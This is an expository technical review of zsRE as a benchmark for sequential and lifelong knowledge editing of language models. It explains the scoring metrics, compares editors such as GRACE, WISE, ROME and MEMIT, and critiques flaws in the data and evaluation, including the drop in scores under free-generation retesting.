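# zsRE as a test of sequential and lifelong knowledge editing

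## The zsRE questions, the stream of edits and the three scores

Knowledge editing means changing single facts in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Models learn facts from text that stops at some date, and they get some of those facts wrong. Retraining for every correction costs too much, so researchers have built methods called editors. An editor takes a question and the answer the model should now give, and adjusts the model until it gives that answer. Each request to change an answer is called an edit.

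zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is a set of short factual questions on which researchers commonly compare editors. Omer Levy and three co-authors built it in 2017 for another purpose. Relation extraction means pulling facts of a given type, such as who designed a building, out of a text. Levy's team turned this into a reading test, in which a system received a passage and a question and had to find the answer in the passage. "Zero-shot" refers to types of fact that the system had not met in training. Editing research kept the questions and answers and dropped the passages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, the paper behind an editor of that name, treat zsRE as closed-book question answering: the model has to answer from whatever its weights hold.

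### What a record holds

For editing, each zsRE record has four parts. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, give this example:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Edit question | What was the date of Air France Flight 447? |
| Target answer | 1 June 2009 |
| Rewording | What's the date of Air France Flight 447? |
| Unrelated question | where is the 7th game of the world series played |

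The editor works from the edit question and the target answer. The rewording and the unrelated question serve for testing afterwards.

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) both report that the rewordings come from back-translation, in which a machine translates the question into another language and back again. The Air France rewording changes little more than a contraction, but *WISE*, by Wang and colleagues, prints a record in which a question about the language of the Garowe Principles, a Somali political agreement, is reworded as one about a monthly football magazine of that name. A test of rewordings on zsRE therefore mixes near-copies with questions on a different subject.

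The unrelated questions come from Natural Questions, Google's collection of queries typed into its search engine, which explains the casual spelling. They usually have nothing to do with the edited fact, which makes them an easy test. Fang and colleagues also ran their editor on WikiBigEdit, a benchmark whose test questions share subjects with the edited facts. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, their editor scored 0.99 on zsRE for leaving other answers unchanged, and 0.65 on WikiBigEdit.

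Whether the target answer is true depends on the record and on the version of the data. One record correctly dates the crash of Air France Flight 447 to 1 June 2009. But *WISE* includes a record that places Berkner Island in South America (it lies in Antarctica) and another that names the film director Aki Kaurismäki as the architect of Lahti Town Hall. For the question of who built the ship USS Leedstown, *WISE* gives the target "Lockheed Shipbuilding" and *HiEdit* gives "Bethlehem Steel", which is correct. If the target is true, the model may already give that answer, so the editor has nothing to change. A false target gives the editor something to change, but the edit then conflicts with whatever else the model has learned about the subject.

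Papers also draw their edits from different portions of the data. Eric Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced the editor MEND in 2022, used 163,196 records for training and 19,086 for testing. Most editors need no training records, and in *WISE*, Wang and colleagues sampled streams of 1,000 and 3,000 edits from the test portion. Eskandar and colleagues took 1,000 edits from a separate group of 1,037 records that comes with the EasyEdit software. The *HiEdit* experiments use training and test sets of about 20,000 records each. Fang and colleagues needed 50,000 edits, more than the usual test portion holds, so they built a larger set from the same source. Two papers that both report "1,000 edits on zsRE" may therefore use different questions and different kinds of target.

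### From one edit to a stream

Let $f_0$ be the unedited model, and let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the question and target of edit number $t$. In sequential editing, the model that comes out of one edit goes into the next, with no reset in between:

$$f_t = \text{Editor}(f_{t-1},\, x_t,\, y_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

Lifelong editing is the same procedure over hundreds of edits or more, with the added requirement that earlier edits and unrelated behaviour survive. In *WISE*, Wang and colleagues wait until the last edit, then test the final model $f_T$ on the questions for all the edits. If each new edit wiped out the one before it, testing every edit immediately would still give a perfect score, but testing after 1,000 edits would find only the last fact in place.

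Researchers can apply the same number of edits in several ways. In single editing, they make one change, test it and restore the original model; Eskandar and colleagues average their one-edit results on zsRE over 1,000 such runs. An editor can also take all the requests as one large batch and change the original model once, or apply them as a sequence of smaller batches. The strictest form of sequential editing applies one edit at a time. *HiEdit* compares three schedules for 8,000 edits: 8,000 weight updates of one edit each, 400 updates of 20, and 80 updates of 100.

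MEMIT, a 2023 editor, shows how much results can differ between making edits in a batch and making them one at a time. It rewrites weight matrices in several feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer model that most weight-changing editors alter. Wang and colleagues tested it both ways on LLaMA-2-7B for *WISE*. After a single edit, the share of edited questions that the model answered with the new answer was 0.84. It was 0.76 after 100 edits in one batch and 0.69 after 1,000 in one batch. When the same numbers of edits were made one at a time, it fell to 0.02 and 0.04. In a batch, MEMIT starts from an intact model and computes one weight change to suit all the requests together. However, someone must collect the requests first, so the model keeps making a known mistake until the batch is ready.

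Damage builds up in a stream of edits because later edits disturb earlier ones. *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two consecutive zsRE edits. The first set the body of water at Smith Mountain Dam to "Swan River". The second used a differently worded question and set it to "Smith River". When asked the first question again, the model answered "Smithan River", a mix of the two targets.

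The example is striking, but its two edits give different answers to questions about the same dam (which is in fact on the Roanoke River). Each question could pass as a rewording of the other, so a model that handled rewordings well could not satisfy both edits. Part of the editor's apparent failure therefore comes from contradictory data.

Averages are better evidence of interference. Xu and colleagues followed the first 50 edits by the WISE editor. Between the 50th edit and the 3,000th, the model's success on those 50 questions fell by 36%, and its success on their rewordings fell by 33%. In *HiEdit*, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with RLEdit, an editor that uses reinforcement learning to train a helper network. After 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, made one at a time, the model gave the target answer for 81% of the edited questions and 79% of the rewordings. For the earliest edits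 in the stream, the two rates averaged 71%.

### Reliability, generalization and locality

Three scores describe the final model. Write $x'_t$ for the rewording and $u_t$ for the unrelated question in record $t$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the notation used here, the definitions in *WISE* read:

$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_T(x_t) = y_t\big]$$

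$$\text{Generalization} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_T(x'_t) = y_t\big]$$

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_T(u_t) = f_0(u_t)\big]$$

Reliability is the share of edited questions for which the model gives the new answer, and generalization is the same share for rewordings of those questions. Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same after editing. Some papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

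Read literally, the formulas give an answer full marks or none. Scorers often give partial credit instead. Fang and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing test with the share of correct tokens, the words or word fragments in which a model writes. For a target of $L$ tokens $y^1, \dots, y^L$ and an answer $\hat{y}$, an edit earns

$$m(y, \hat{y}) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}^{\,j} = y^{j}\big].$$

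*WISE* lists a failure in which the model answered "Leez Shipbuilding" when the target was "Lockheed Shipbuilding". The strict formula scores this answer zero, but counting matching tokens can still give credit for "Shipbuilding". Teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct preceding tokens before predicting each new one, also raises scores.

Reliability and generalization do not start from zero either. *WISE* reports that the unedited LLaMA-2-7B already scores 0.36 on the target answers, and the unedited Mistral-7B 0.39. In *HiEdit*, the unedited Llama-3-8B gets 37% on the edit questions and 36% on the rewordings. A generalization score of 0.36 may therefore mean that the edits did nothing for reworded questions.

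### Two measures under the name of locality

The locality formula above measures how often the edited model gives the same answer to an unrelated question as the unedited model did, whether or not that answer is correct, so an editor that changes nothing scores 1.00.

The results in *HiEdit*, by Wang and colleagues, show that its score is instead accuracy on unrelated questions. The paper says it compares the edited model's answer with the original output, but an unedited model would then score 100%. The unedited Llama-3-8B scores 38.64% and the unedited Gemma-2-9B 39.46%, so the reference must be the correct answer in the data set.

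A score of 0.39 therefore indicates severe damage if it measures agreement, but is normal if it measures accuracy. Dividing by the unedited model's score does not make the two measures comparable. Suppose that an unedited model answers 39 of 100 unrelated questions correctly, and that editing changes 20 of its answers. Agreement is then 0.80. Accuracy could be as low as 19%, if every change makes a correct answer wrong, or as high as 59%, if every change corrects a wrong one. If ten changes do each, accuracy stays at 39% despite the damage.

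After 8,000 edits with the HiEdit editor, Llama-3-8B scores 48.42% on the unrelated questions, almost ten points more than before editing. The many short-answer edits probably taught the model the answer format used in scoring. An agreement score would count those improvements as harm.

### How an average can hide a failure

Many papers condense the three scores into one number. *WISE* and *LOKI* use the arithmetic mean, the sum divided by three. Fang and colleagues use the geometric mean, the cube root of the product. For GRACE, an editor that keeps its edits in a list outside the model's weights, they report a reliability of 1.00, a generalization of 0.05 and a locality of 1.00 after 500 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B. The two means of these scores are

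$$\frac{1.00 + 0.05 + 1.00}{3} = 0.68, \qquad \sqrt[3]{1.00 \times 0.05 \times 1.00} = 0.37.$$

An arithmetic mean of 0.68 suggests a decent all-round editor. In fact the edits almost never carry over to a rewording.

The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, *WISE* reports scores of 0.93, 0.08 and 1.00 for GRACE, and 0.69, 0.65 and 0.62 for MEMIT with all the edits applied in one batch. GRACE has a slightly higher arithmetic mean (0.67 against 0.65), but MEMIT has a much higher geometric mean (0.65 against 0.42).

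A failed score lowers the geometric mean sharply only when it is close to zero, and under lenient scoring it may not be. Eskandar and colleagues report scores of 1.00, 0.37 and 1.00 for GRACE after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The geometric mean of these scores is a respectable 0.72, even though the generalization score of 0.37 is about what the unedited Llama-3-8B achieves in *HiEdit*.

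## 2022 to 2024: GRACE and WISE keep edits apart from the original weights

Most early editors changed the model's own weights and stopped working well after a fairly short series of edits. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Peter Hase and others that editing performance dropped dramatically after only ten edits to the same model. Many editors also needed material that the operator of a deployed model may not have, such as the original training data or a large set of practice edits. GRACE was designed to need only the failed question and its correct answer. It leaves all the weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate list.

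### How GRACE stores an edit

Each layer of a language model turns the vectors it receives into new vectors for the next layer. GRACE attaches its list, the codebook, to one layer. Every entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that reached the layer when the model read the edited question. The value is the vector the layer outputs instead of its usual one when the entry applies. The radius sets how close another question's vector must be to the key for the entry to apply.

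When a question arrives as a vector $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_i$, with value $v_i$ and radius $\epsilon_i$, and computes

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert h - k_i \rVert < \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f(h)$ is the layer's original output. A question that lies outside the radius therefore gets exactly the answer that the unedited model would give. To find the value for a new edit, GRACE starts with a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, for up to 100 steps, until the model produces the target answer.

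New entries start with a radius $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ that the user chooses. What GRACE does with an edit depends on its distance $d$ from the nearest key. If $d$ is greater than $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_{\text{init}}$, GRACE adds a new entry. If $d$ is smaller and the two answers agree, it expands the old entry's radius by $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ and adds nothing. If the answers differ, it splits the space between them by adding an entry and setting both radii to $d/2$. Suppose that the stored radius and the initial radius are both 1:

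| Distance of the new edit | Answer | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | same or different | add | a new entry with radius 1 |
| 1.5 | same | expand | the stored radius grows to 2 |
| 1.5 | different | split | both entries have radius 0.75 |

Splitting prevents overlap, but it shrinks the area the older entry covers. A rewording at distance 0.9 from the older entry's key would have matched before the split but doesn't match after it.

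### 1,000 edits to a small T5

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on a 60-million-parameter T5 model trained on Natural Questions. They made 1,000 zsRE edits one at a time and scored the final model by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer.

| Method | F1 on past edits | F1 on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on each edit | 0.82 | 0.56 |
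| Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on past edits | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| MEND | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Defer | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| GRACE | 0.96 | 0.69 |

Retraining on past edits preserved them almost perfectly but badly hurt performance on the original task. Defer uses one small network to determine when to override the model and another to supply the replacement. After 1,000 edits, both of its scores were the same as the unedited model's, so the edits apparently had no effect.

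MEND did worse than no editing at all, but the test put it at a disadvantage. MEND uses a helper network to turn an edit into a weight change, and that network normally learns from a large set of training edits. Hartvigsen and colleagues provided no such set and trained the network on the stream itself. The lack of prior training doesn't fully explain the poor result, because Wang and colleagues did train the network in advance for their comparison with WISE, and MEND's reliability on LLaMA-2-7B still fell from 0.95 after one edit to 0.26 after ten and zero after 100.

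GRACE needed only 137 keys for the 1,000 edits. Each entry held 1,537 numbers, so the codebook was 0.35% of the size of T5. GRACE needed so few keys partly because the stream consisted of 200 questions in five wordings each. For instance, one key served five versions of a question about the war in which Carlos W. Colby fought. Another covered several questions about the architect of the Queen Victoria Building, along with "Who was the Queen Victoria Building designed for?", which is a different question. Because all five wordings were in the stream, the 0.96 measures how well GRACE retained questions it had already processed, and does not show that an edit carries over to a new wording.

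Hartvigsen and colleagues ran a longer test of whether GRACE's edits carry over to new wordings. They took 1,000 facts with ten wordings each, put a random half of the wordings in the pool of edits and held back the rest. Over 3,000 edits, F1 on the held-back wordings rose steadily. It rose more when GRACE was in one of the middle layers or had a larger initial radius, although a larger radius also did more damage to performance on the original task. In a related run of 1,000 inputs with a small initial radius of 0.1, 60% of the held-back wordings eventually fell within some entry's radius, which took 547 entries. The model answered most of those wordings correctly.

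So GRACE could generalize in T5. But about five other wordings of each fact were available for the stream of edits, whereas in the usual zsRE setup the model is edited on one wording and tested on another.

### How WISE divides the work

Each entry in GRACE's codebook replaces one vector and is matched to inputs by distance. Wang and colleagues suspected that this amounts to memorizing questions, and that edits made in weights would carry over better to rewordings. Their editor, WISE, fine-tunes a copy of one feed-forward weight matrix, called the side memory, and leaves the original matrix unchanged.

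For each question, WISE has to choose between the original matrix $W$ and the side memory $W'$. If $a(x)$ is the vector that question $x$ feeds into the matrix, the routing score is

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert a(x)\,(W' - W) \rVert_2 .$$

WISE scores each input by how much the layer's output would change if the layer used the side memory instead of the original weights. It uses the side memory when the score exceeds a threshold, the lowest score any edit has received so far.

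Before any editing, the matrices are identical and every score is zero. Fine-tuning raises the score of an edited question $x_e$, but it can also raise the score of an unrelated question $x_i$. WISE therefore adds a margin loss to the training:

$$L_a = \max(0, \Delta(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - \Delta(x_e)) + \max\big(0, \gamma - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i))\big).$$

Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$. With these settings, training pushes the values for unrelated questions below 5 and those for edited questions above 20, and keeps the two at least 10 apart. An unrelated question with a value of 8 and an edited one with a value of 15 would give a loss of 3 + 5 + 3 = 11.

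This loss requires unrelated questions. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives no WISE results on three other data sets, because only zsRE came with such questions. The unrelated questions in zsRE come from Natural Questions, as do the questions in its locality test. A perfect locality score on zsRE shows that the router can recognize a kind of question it was trained on.

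Hundreds of edits to the same matrix can also overwrite one another. WISE divides them into groups, two by default, and gives each group its own copy of the side memory. A random mask lets each group change only 20% of the entries in its copy, so two groups overlap on about 4% of the entries ($0.2^2$). The Ties-Merge procedure then combines the copies by dropping small changes, choosing a direction (up or down) for each weight, and averaging the changes in that direction. In a trial with 100 edits, Ties-Merge gave a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for a plain weighted average.

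Letting the masks overlap raised reliability from 0.64 to 0.73 with five groups and 1,000 edits, although Wang and colleagues present the masks as a way to keep groups from conflicting. Removing the random text placed before the edit question during training had a larger effect, lowering reliability by 0.15 and generalization by 0.17 after 1,000 edits.

A variant called WISE-Retrieve keeps several side memories instead of merging them into one. For each question, it uses the side memory with the highest routing score.

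### Results on LLaMA-2-7B

Wang and colleagues compared WISE with earlier editors on streams of up to 1,000 zsRE edits, and a few of the methods on 3,000. ROME rewrites a single feed-forward matrix for each fact. FT-EWC fine-tunes the model but penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier edits. MEMIT appears here only in its easier batch form. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality, in that order.

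| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 0.98 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.56 / 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.03 / 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.00 | – |
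| FT-EWC | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.82 / 0.76 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.69 / 0.08 | – |
| MEMIT, one batch | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.72 / 0.97 | 0.76 / 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.53 / 0.47 |

A single ROME edit works well, but repeated editing destroys both the edits and the rest of the model's knowledge. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes the same decline for ROME and MEMIT on zsRE streams in GPT2-XL and LLaMA-3-8B, where the models kept only some of the latest edits and lost earlier ones. Fine-tuning fails differently. With FT-EWC, the model still gets most edits right after 1,000, but a single edit is enough to change its answers to 98% of unrelated questions.

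### Why GRACE missed the rewordings

To find out why GRACE generalized so badly in LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues made 15 edits with it and measured how far the rewordings were from the nearest keys. New edits repeatedly fell near old ones with different answers, so the split rule kept shrinking the radii until the rewordings were outside them. Initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 all gave low generalization. A radius of 500 doesn't help because nearly every new edit then counts as close to an existing one, and a split sets the radius to half the distance between the two keys, whatever its initial value.

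But shrinking radii can't be the full explanation, because GRACE already fails to generalize after one edit, when there is nothing to split. Its generalization score is then 0.36, the same as the unedited model's accuracy, so most rewordings must have been outside even the initial radius.

Wang and colleagues blame the choice of key. LLaMA is a decoder-only model, and GRACE takes its key from the last token of the question, where the model predicts the next word. They argue that this vector represents meaning poorly and that vectors from an encoder capture it better. T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole question before the model starts to answer. Their evidence is indirect and consists of the good results on T5 and other researchers' work on measuring similarity in decoder-only models.

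*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) used 500 records from CounterFact, another editing data set, to measure the distance from each edit to a rewording and to an unrelated prompt that shared many of its words. The unrelated prompt was often closer, and in those cases no radius around the edit can include the rewording and exclude the unrelated prompt. zsRE's locality questions are too easy to expose this problem.

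Decoder-only models seem to hold the information that GRACE needs. Fang and colleagues built an editor on GRACE that draws its keys from several tokens and matches them by direction instead of distance. It scores 0.84 to 0.93 on rewordings after 1,000 edits. But it changes several parts of GRACE at once, so its success doesn't show that the last token was the problem.

The T5 and LLaMA experiments also used different edit streams. In the T5 stream, the same fact could appear in several wordings, so GRACE could widen an entry or store a second key for the fact, and a new wording had several chances to fall close to a stored key. In the LLaMA stream, each fact had only one wording. Neither team ran GRACE on LLaMA with several wordings per fact, or on T5 with one, so it remains unclear how much of the contrast is due to the type of model.

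The final score of 0.08 is also surprisingly low. If rewordings merely missed the codebook, the unedited model would answer them and score about 0.36, roughly what Eskandar and colleagues found for GRACE in a newer Llama model. The much lower score suggests that many rewordings triggered the wrong entry, which is plausible because zsRE repeats the same question patterns with different names. GRACE and the unedited model may also have been scored differently. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues reported that GRACE scored 0.08 on rewordings after one edit and 0.00 after ten and 100; the final version has 0.36, 0.16 and 0.15. Fang and colleagues also found scores of 0.02 to 0.05 in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the general failure is well supported, but the exact figures are less reliable.

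### Does WISE overcome the "impossible triangle"?

Wang and colleagues write that in lifelong editing, neither editors that change the model's weights nor editors that retrieve stored vectors can achieve reliability, generalization and locality together. They call this an "impossible triangle" and claim that WISE overcomes it. The triangle is a pattern in test results, and nobody has proved that it must hold. In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) found a similar divide across a wider range of tasks. Most weight-changing editors damaged the model after a few sequential edits, while editors that preserved the weights struggled when a question about an edited fact came in a different form.

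WISE has the best balance in the 2024 comparison, with a mean score of 0.83 after 1,000 edits. The runner-up, GRACE, has 0.67. The advantage of WISE over FT-EWC is almost entirely in locality. FT-EWC scores 0.76 on the edits and 0.69 on their rewordings, only slightly below the 0.77 and 0.72 of WISE. The side memory in WISE learns about as well as an ordinary fine-tuned matrix, and the router keeps unrelated questions from reaching it.

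Without the routing loss, WISE scores 0.84 for reliability, 0.79 for generalization and 0.72 for locality after 1,000 edits. Adding the loss raises locality by 0.28 and lowers the other two scores by 0.07 each. This is the trade-off in the triangle, but it is much more favorable in WISE than in other editors.

WISE's reliability also falls as edits accumulate, from 0.98 after one edit to 0.77 after 1,000 and 0.58 after 3,000, which matches MEMIT's score when it makes the edits in one batch. The unedited model already scores 0.36, so WISE closes about 64% of the gap to a perfect score at 1,000 edits but only about 34% at 3,000. Wang and colleagues' conference slides more modestly report an editing success rate above 70%, with full locality, after 1,000 edits.

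Keeping several side memories helps only a little. WISE-Retrieve reaches 0.61 for reliability and 0.58 for generalization after 3,000 edits. It would reach 0.75 and 0.70 if it always picked the right side memory, but it picks the right one only about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues raised that rate to nearly 88% by replaying earlier edits during training, so that a new side memory learned to stay inactive for them.

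Even the perfect locality depends on the model. Fang and colleagues measured 0.99 after 1,000 edits in two Llama models, but in Qwen-2.5-7B locality fell from 1.00 after 100 edits to 0.80 after 500 and 0.60 after 1,000. The threshold may be part of the cause. It is the lowest score of any edit so far, so it can fall but never rise as edits accumulate, and a lower threshold lets more unrelated questions reach the side memory. Reliability in the same three models was between 0.55 and 0.63, well below the 0.77 in LLaMA-2-7B. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports far lower figures when the model has to write its answers unaided.

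## 2023 to 2025: EasyEdit, KnowEdit and the retest with free generation

Early editors each came with their own code and test setup, which made their scores hard to compare. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) runs many editors through one interface. A researcher picks a model and an editor, then supplies the edit question, the target answer and the test questions. EasyEdit returns the edited model and its scores. Every editor implements the same function, so a new one can use the existing test code.

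EasyEdit has a switch for single or sequential editing, but published tables don't always state which was used. The zsRE table in *EasyEdit* doesn't, and it lists a reliability of 92% for ROME on LLaMA-2-7B. In *WISE*, ROME scored 0.01 on the same model after 1,000 sequential edits, so the 92% almost certainly comes from single edits.

### KnowEdit and portability

The EasyEdit team also built a benchmark, KnowEdit, which Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, describe. It has six data sets and three kinds of task:

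| Task | Data set | What the edits do |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | WikiData-recent | add facts entered in Wikidata after July 2022 |
| Modification | zsRE | change answers to short factual questions |
| Modification | WikiBio | replace invented sentences in biographies |
| Modification | WikiData-counterfact | plant false facts about popular subjects |
| Modification | ConvSent | change the sentiment a chatbot expresses on a topic |
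| Erasure | Sanitation | make the model answer "I don't know" to questions about private information |

zsRE contributes 10,000 training records and 1,230 test records. KnowEdit scores them differently from the studies described so far. It combines reliability and generalization into one score, edit success. It also replaces the unrelated questions from Natural Questions with questions closer to the edit, for instance about other attributes of the same subject.

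KnowEdit also scores portability, which measures whether an edit carries over to related questions. Some use another name for the subject. Others require a further step of reasoning. For example, if an edit changes who is president of the United States, the answer to "Who is the First Lady?" should change too. A third group reverses the relation, so after an edit changes a person's spouse, the model should also name that person when asked who the new spouse is married to.

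The table gives the zsRE results for Llama-2-7b-chat, in percent. FT-L and FT-M both fine-tune one feed-forward layer, but FT-M uses a more standard training objective. AdaLoRA trains small added matrices. SERAC sends questions about edited facts to a separate small model, and ICE puts the new fact into the prompt.

| Editor | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.67 | 56.48 | 30.23 |
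| ICE | 66.01 | 63.94 | 23.14 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.00 | 58.03 | 75.76 |
| MEND | 96.74 | 60.41 | 92.79 |
| ROME | 96.77 | 52.63 | 53.67 |
| MEMIT | 95.37 | 52.67 | 48.32 |
| FT-L | 53.93 | 45.64 | 73.42 |
| FT-M | 99.98 | 60.31 | 89.78 |

These figures aren't labelled either, but they too must come from single edits. Zhang and colleagues separately tested a stream of edits that mixed zsRE with the two Wikidata sets. AdaLoRA was fairly stable up to about 100 edits, but by 1,000 edits AdaLoRA, ROME and FT-L had all dropped sharply on every measure.

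The closer locality questions make a large difference. ROME's locality score falls from 99.6% in *EasyEdit* to 53.7% here, and SERAC's falls from 100% to 30.2%. The two tests used slightly different versions of LLaMA-2, and the developers fixed bugs in ROME in between, but neither change seems enough to explain gaps this large.

The portability scores are harder to trust. In *EasyEdit*, GRACE gets 0.43% of rewordings right but has a portability of 56.87%. An edit that fails on a rewording can hardly support further reasoning, so the unedited model probably already earned most of those points through partial credit. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) let the model write its own answers to KnowEdit's zsRE questions. The unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat had a portability of 4.5%, and GRACE had zero.

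### Four changes to the scoring

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues tested whether editors could correct mistakes that models actually make. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and ran six editors on it through EasyEdit. After single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, the model answered an average of only 38.5% of the questions correctly across the editors. The average on zsRE was 41% with the same scoring, so the new questions were not the main reason for the low result.

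What had changed was the scoring, in four ways:

- **Prompt.** The usual test repeats the edit question exactly as the editor saw it. Yang and colleagues put "Please answer the question" in front and framed the question with "Q:" and "A:".
- **Teacher forcing.** The usual test relies on it. The new one uses free generation, in which the model continues from whatever it has written.
- **Length.** The usual test cuts the output at the length of the target. The new one lets the model write until it produces a stop marker, such as a full stop or a line break.
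- **Matching.** The usual score is the share of matching tokens. In the new test, another model, GPT-4o-mini, judges the whole answer right or wrong.

Suppose the target is "University of East Anglia", each word is one token, and the edited model's first choice is "College". Under teacher forcing, the scorer marks that token wrong and replaces it with "University" before the model continues. The model then predicts "of", "East" and "Anglia", and scores 3/4. In free generation, the model has to continue from "College", and may well write "College of William and Mary". If that answer is cut to four tokens and matched by position, it still scores 1/4 for "of", though a judge would give it zero.

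*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing conveniently lets the model predict all the answer tokens in a single pass. But teacher forcing requires the correct answer, which isn't available when the model is in use.

Yang and colleagues tested the changes in various combinations on 3,000 QAEdit questions, with single edits to Llama-3-8b. Put in sequence, their results show how reliability falls as each change joins the previous ones:

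| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| + instruction in the prompt | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| + free generation | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| + judge instead of token matching | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| + no cut at the target's length | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

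WISE loses most at the last step. Edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. One wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong. Users would notice such a fault, but a model that repeats the right name has learned the edited fact.

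GRACE fails when the prompt changes. It looks up edits by the vector at the last token of the input, and the new prompt ends in "A:" instead of the question's last token, so the lookup probably doesn't find the edit. When the prompt is just the question, free generation barely lowers GRACE's score (0.998 to 0.996), but removing the length limit cuts its judged score from 0.992 to 0.301.

### zsRE before and after

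On zsRE, the new scoring lowered average reliability after single edits across three models from 0.956 to 0.438. GRACE and WISE account for much of the drop, averaging 0.06 under the new scoring compared with 0.64 for the other four editors.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 zsRE edits one at a time. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat, with the usual score first and the new score second.

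| Editor | Reliability, 1 edit | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 → 0.562 | 0.935 → 0.517 | 0.583 → 0.036 |
| WISE | 0.999 → 0.139 | 0.756 → 0.215 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| GRACE | 0.986 → 0.033 | 0.317 → 0.025 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| MEMIT | 0.950 → 0.685 | 0.035 → 0.000 | 0.014 → 0.000 |
| ROME | 0.964 → 0.741 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.000 |
| MEND | 0.967 → 0.288 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |

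ROME and MEMIT do best after one edit and fail completely after 1,000, however they are scored. For these two methods, the usual test had already shown the damage from a long stream of edits.

WISE, by contrast, scores higher under the new test after 1,000 edits (0.215) than after one (0.139), so accumulated damage can't explain its low score. The model has trouble expressing even a single edit when it writes an answer freely. The later score may be higher because training on a thousand short answers helped the model stop generating in time.

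FT-M has the highest reliability at 1,000 edits, but its locality falls from 0.583 to 0.036 under free generation, which means the model answers almost every unrelated question differently than it did before editing. Its reliability also does not hold across models, dropping from 0.879 to 0.013 on Llama-3-8b.

### The unexplained GRACE result

GRACE's score of 0.317 is odd even under the usual scoring. *WISE* reports 0.93 for GRACE after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, and Eskandar and colleagues found 1.00 after 1,000 edits to a Llama-3 model. GRACE's design should keep it from forgetting much, because an edited question lies at distance zero from its own key.

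In this run, reliability (0.317) was almost the same as generalization (0.312), and both were close to the 0.36 that *WISE* reports for an unedited LLaMA-2-7B. The model seems to have answered most of the edited questions as if GRACE had stored nothing. The same happened with Mistral-7b (0.351) and Llama-3-8b (0.264), so the choice of model is unlikely to be the cause. A fault in the code or settings, such as losing the codebook between edits, would produce this pattern, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* does not explain the result.

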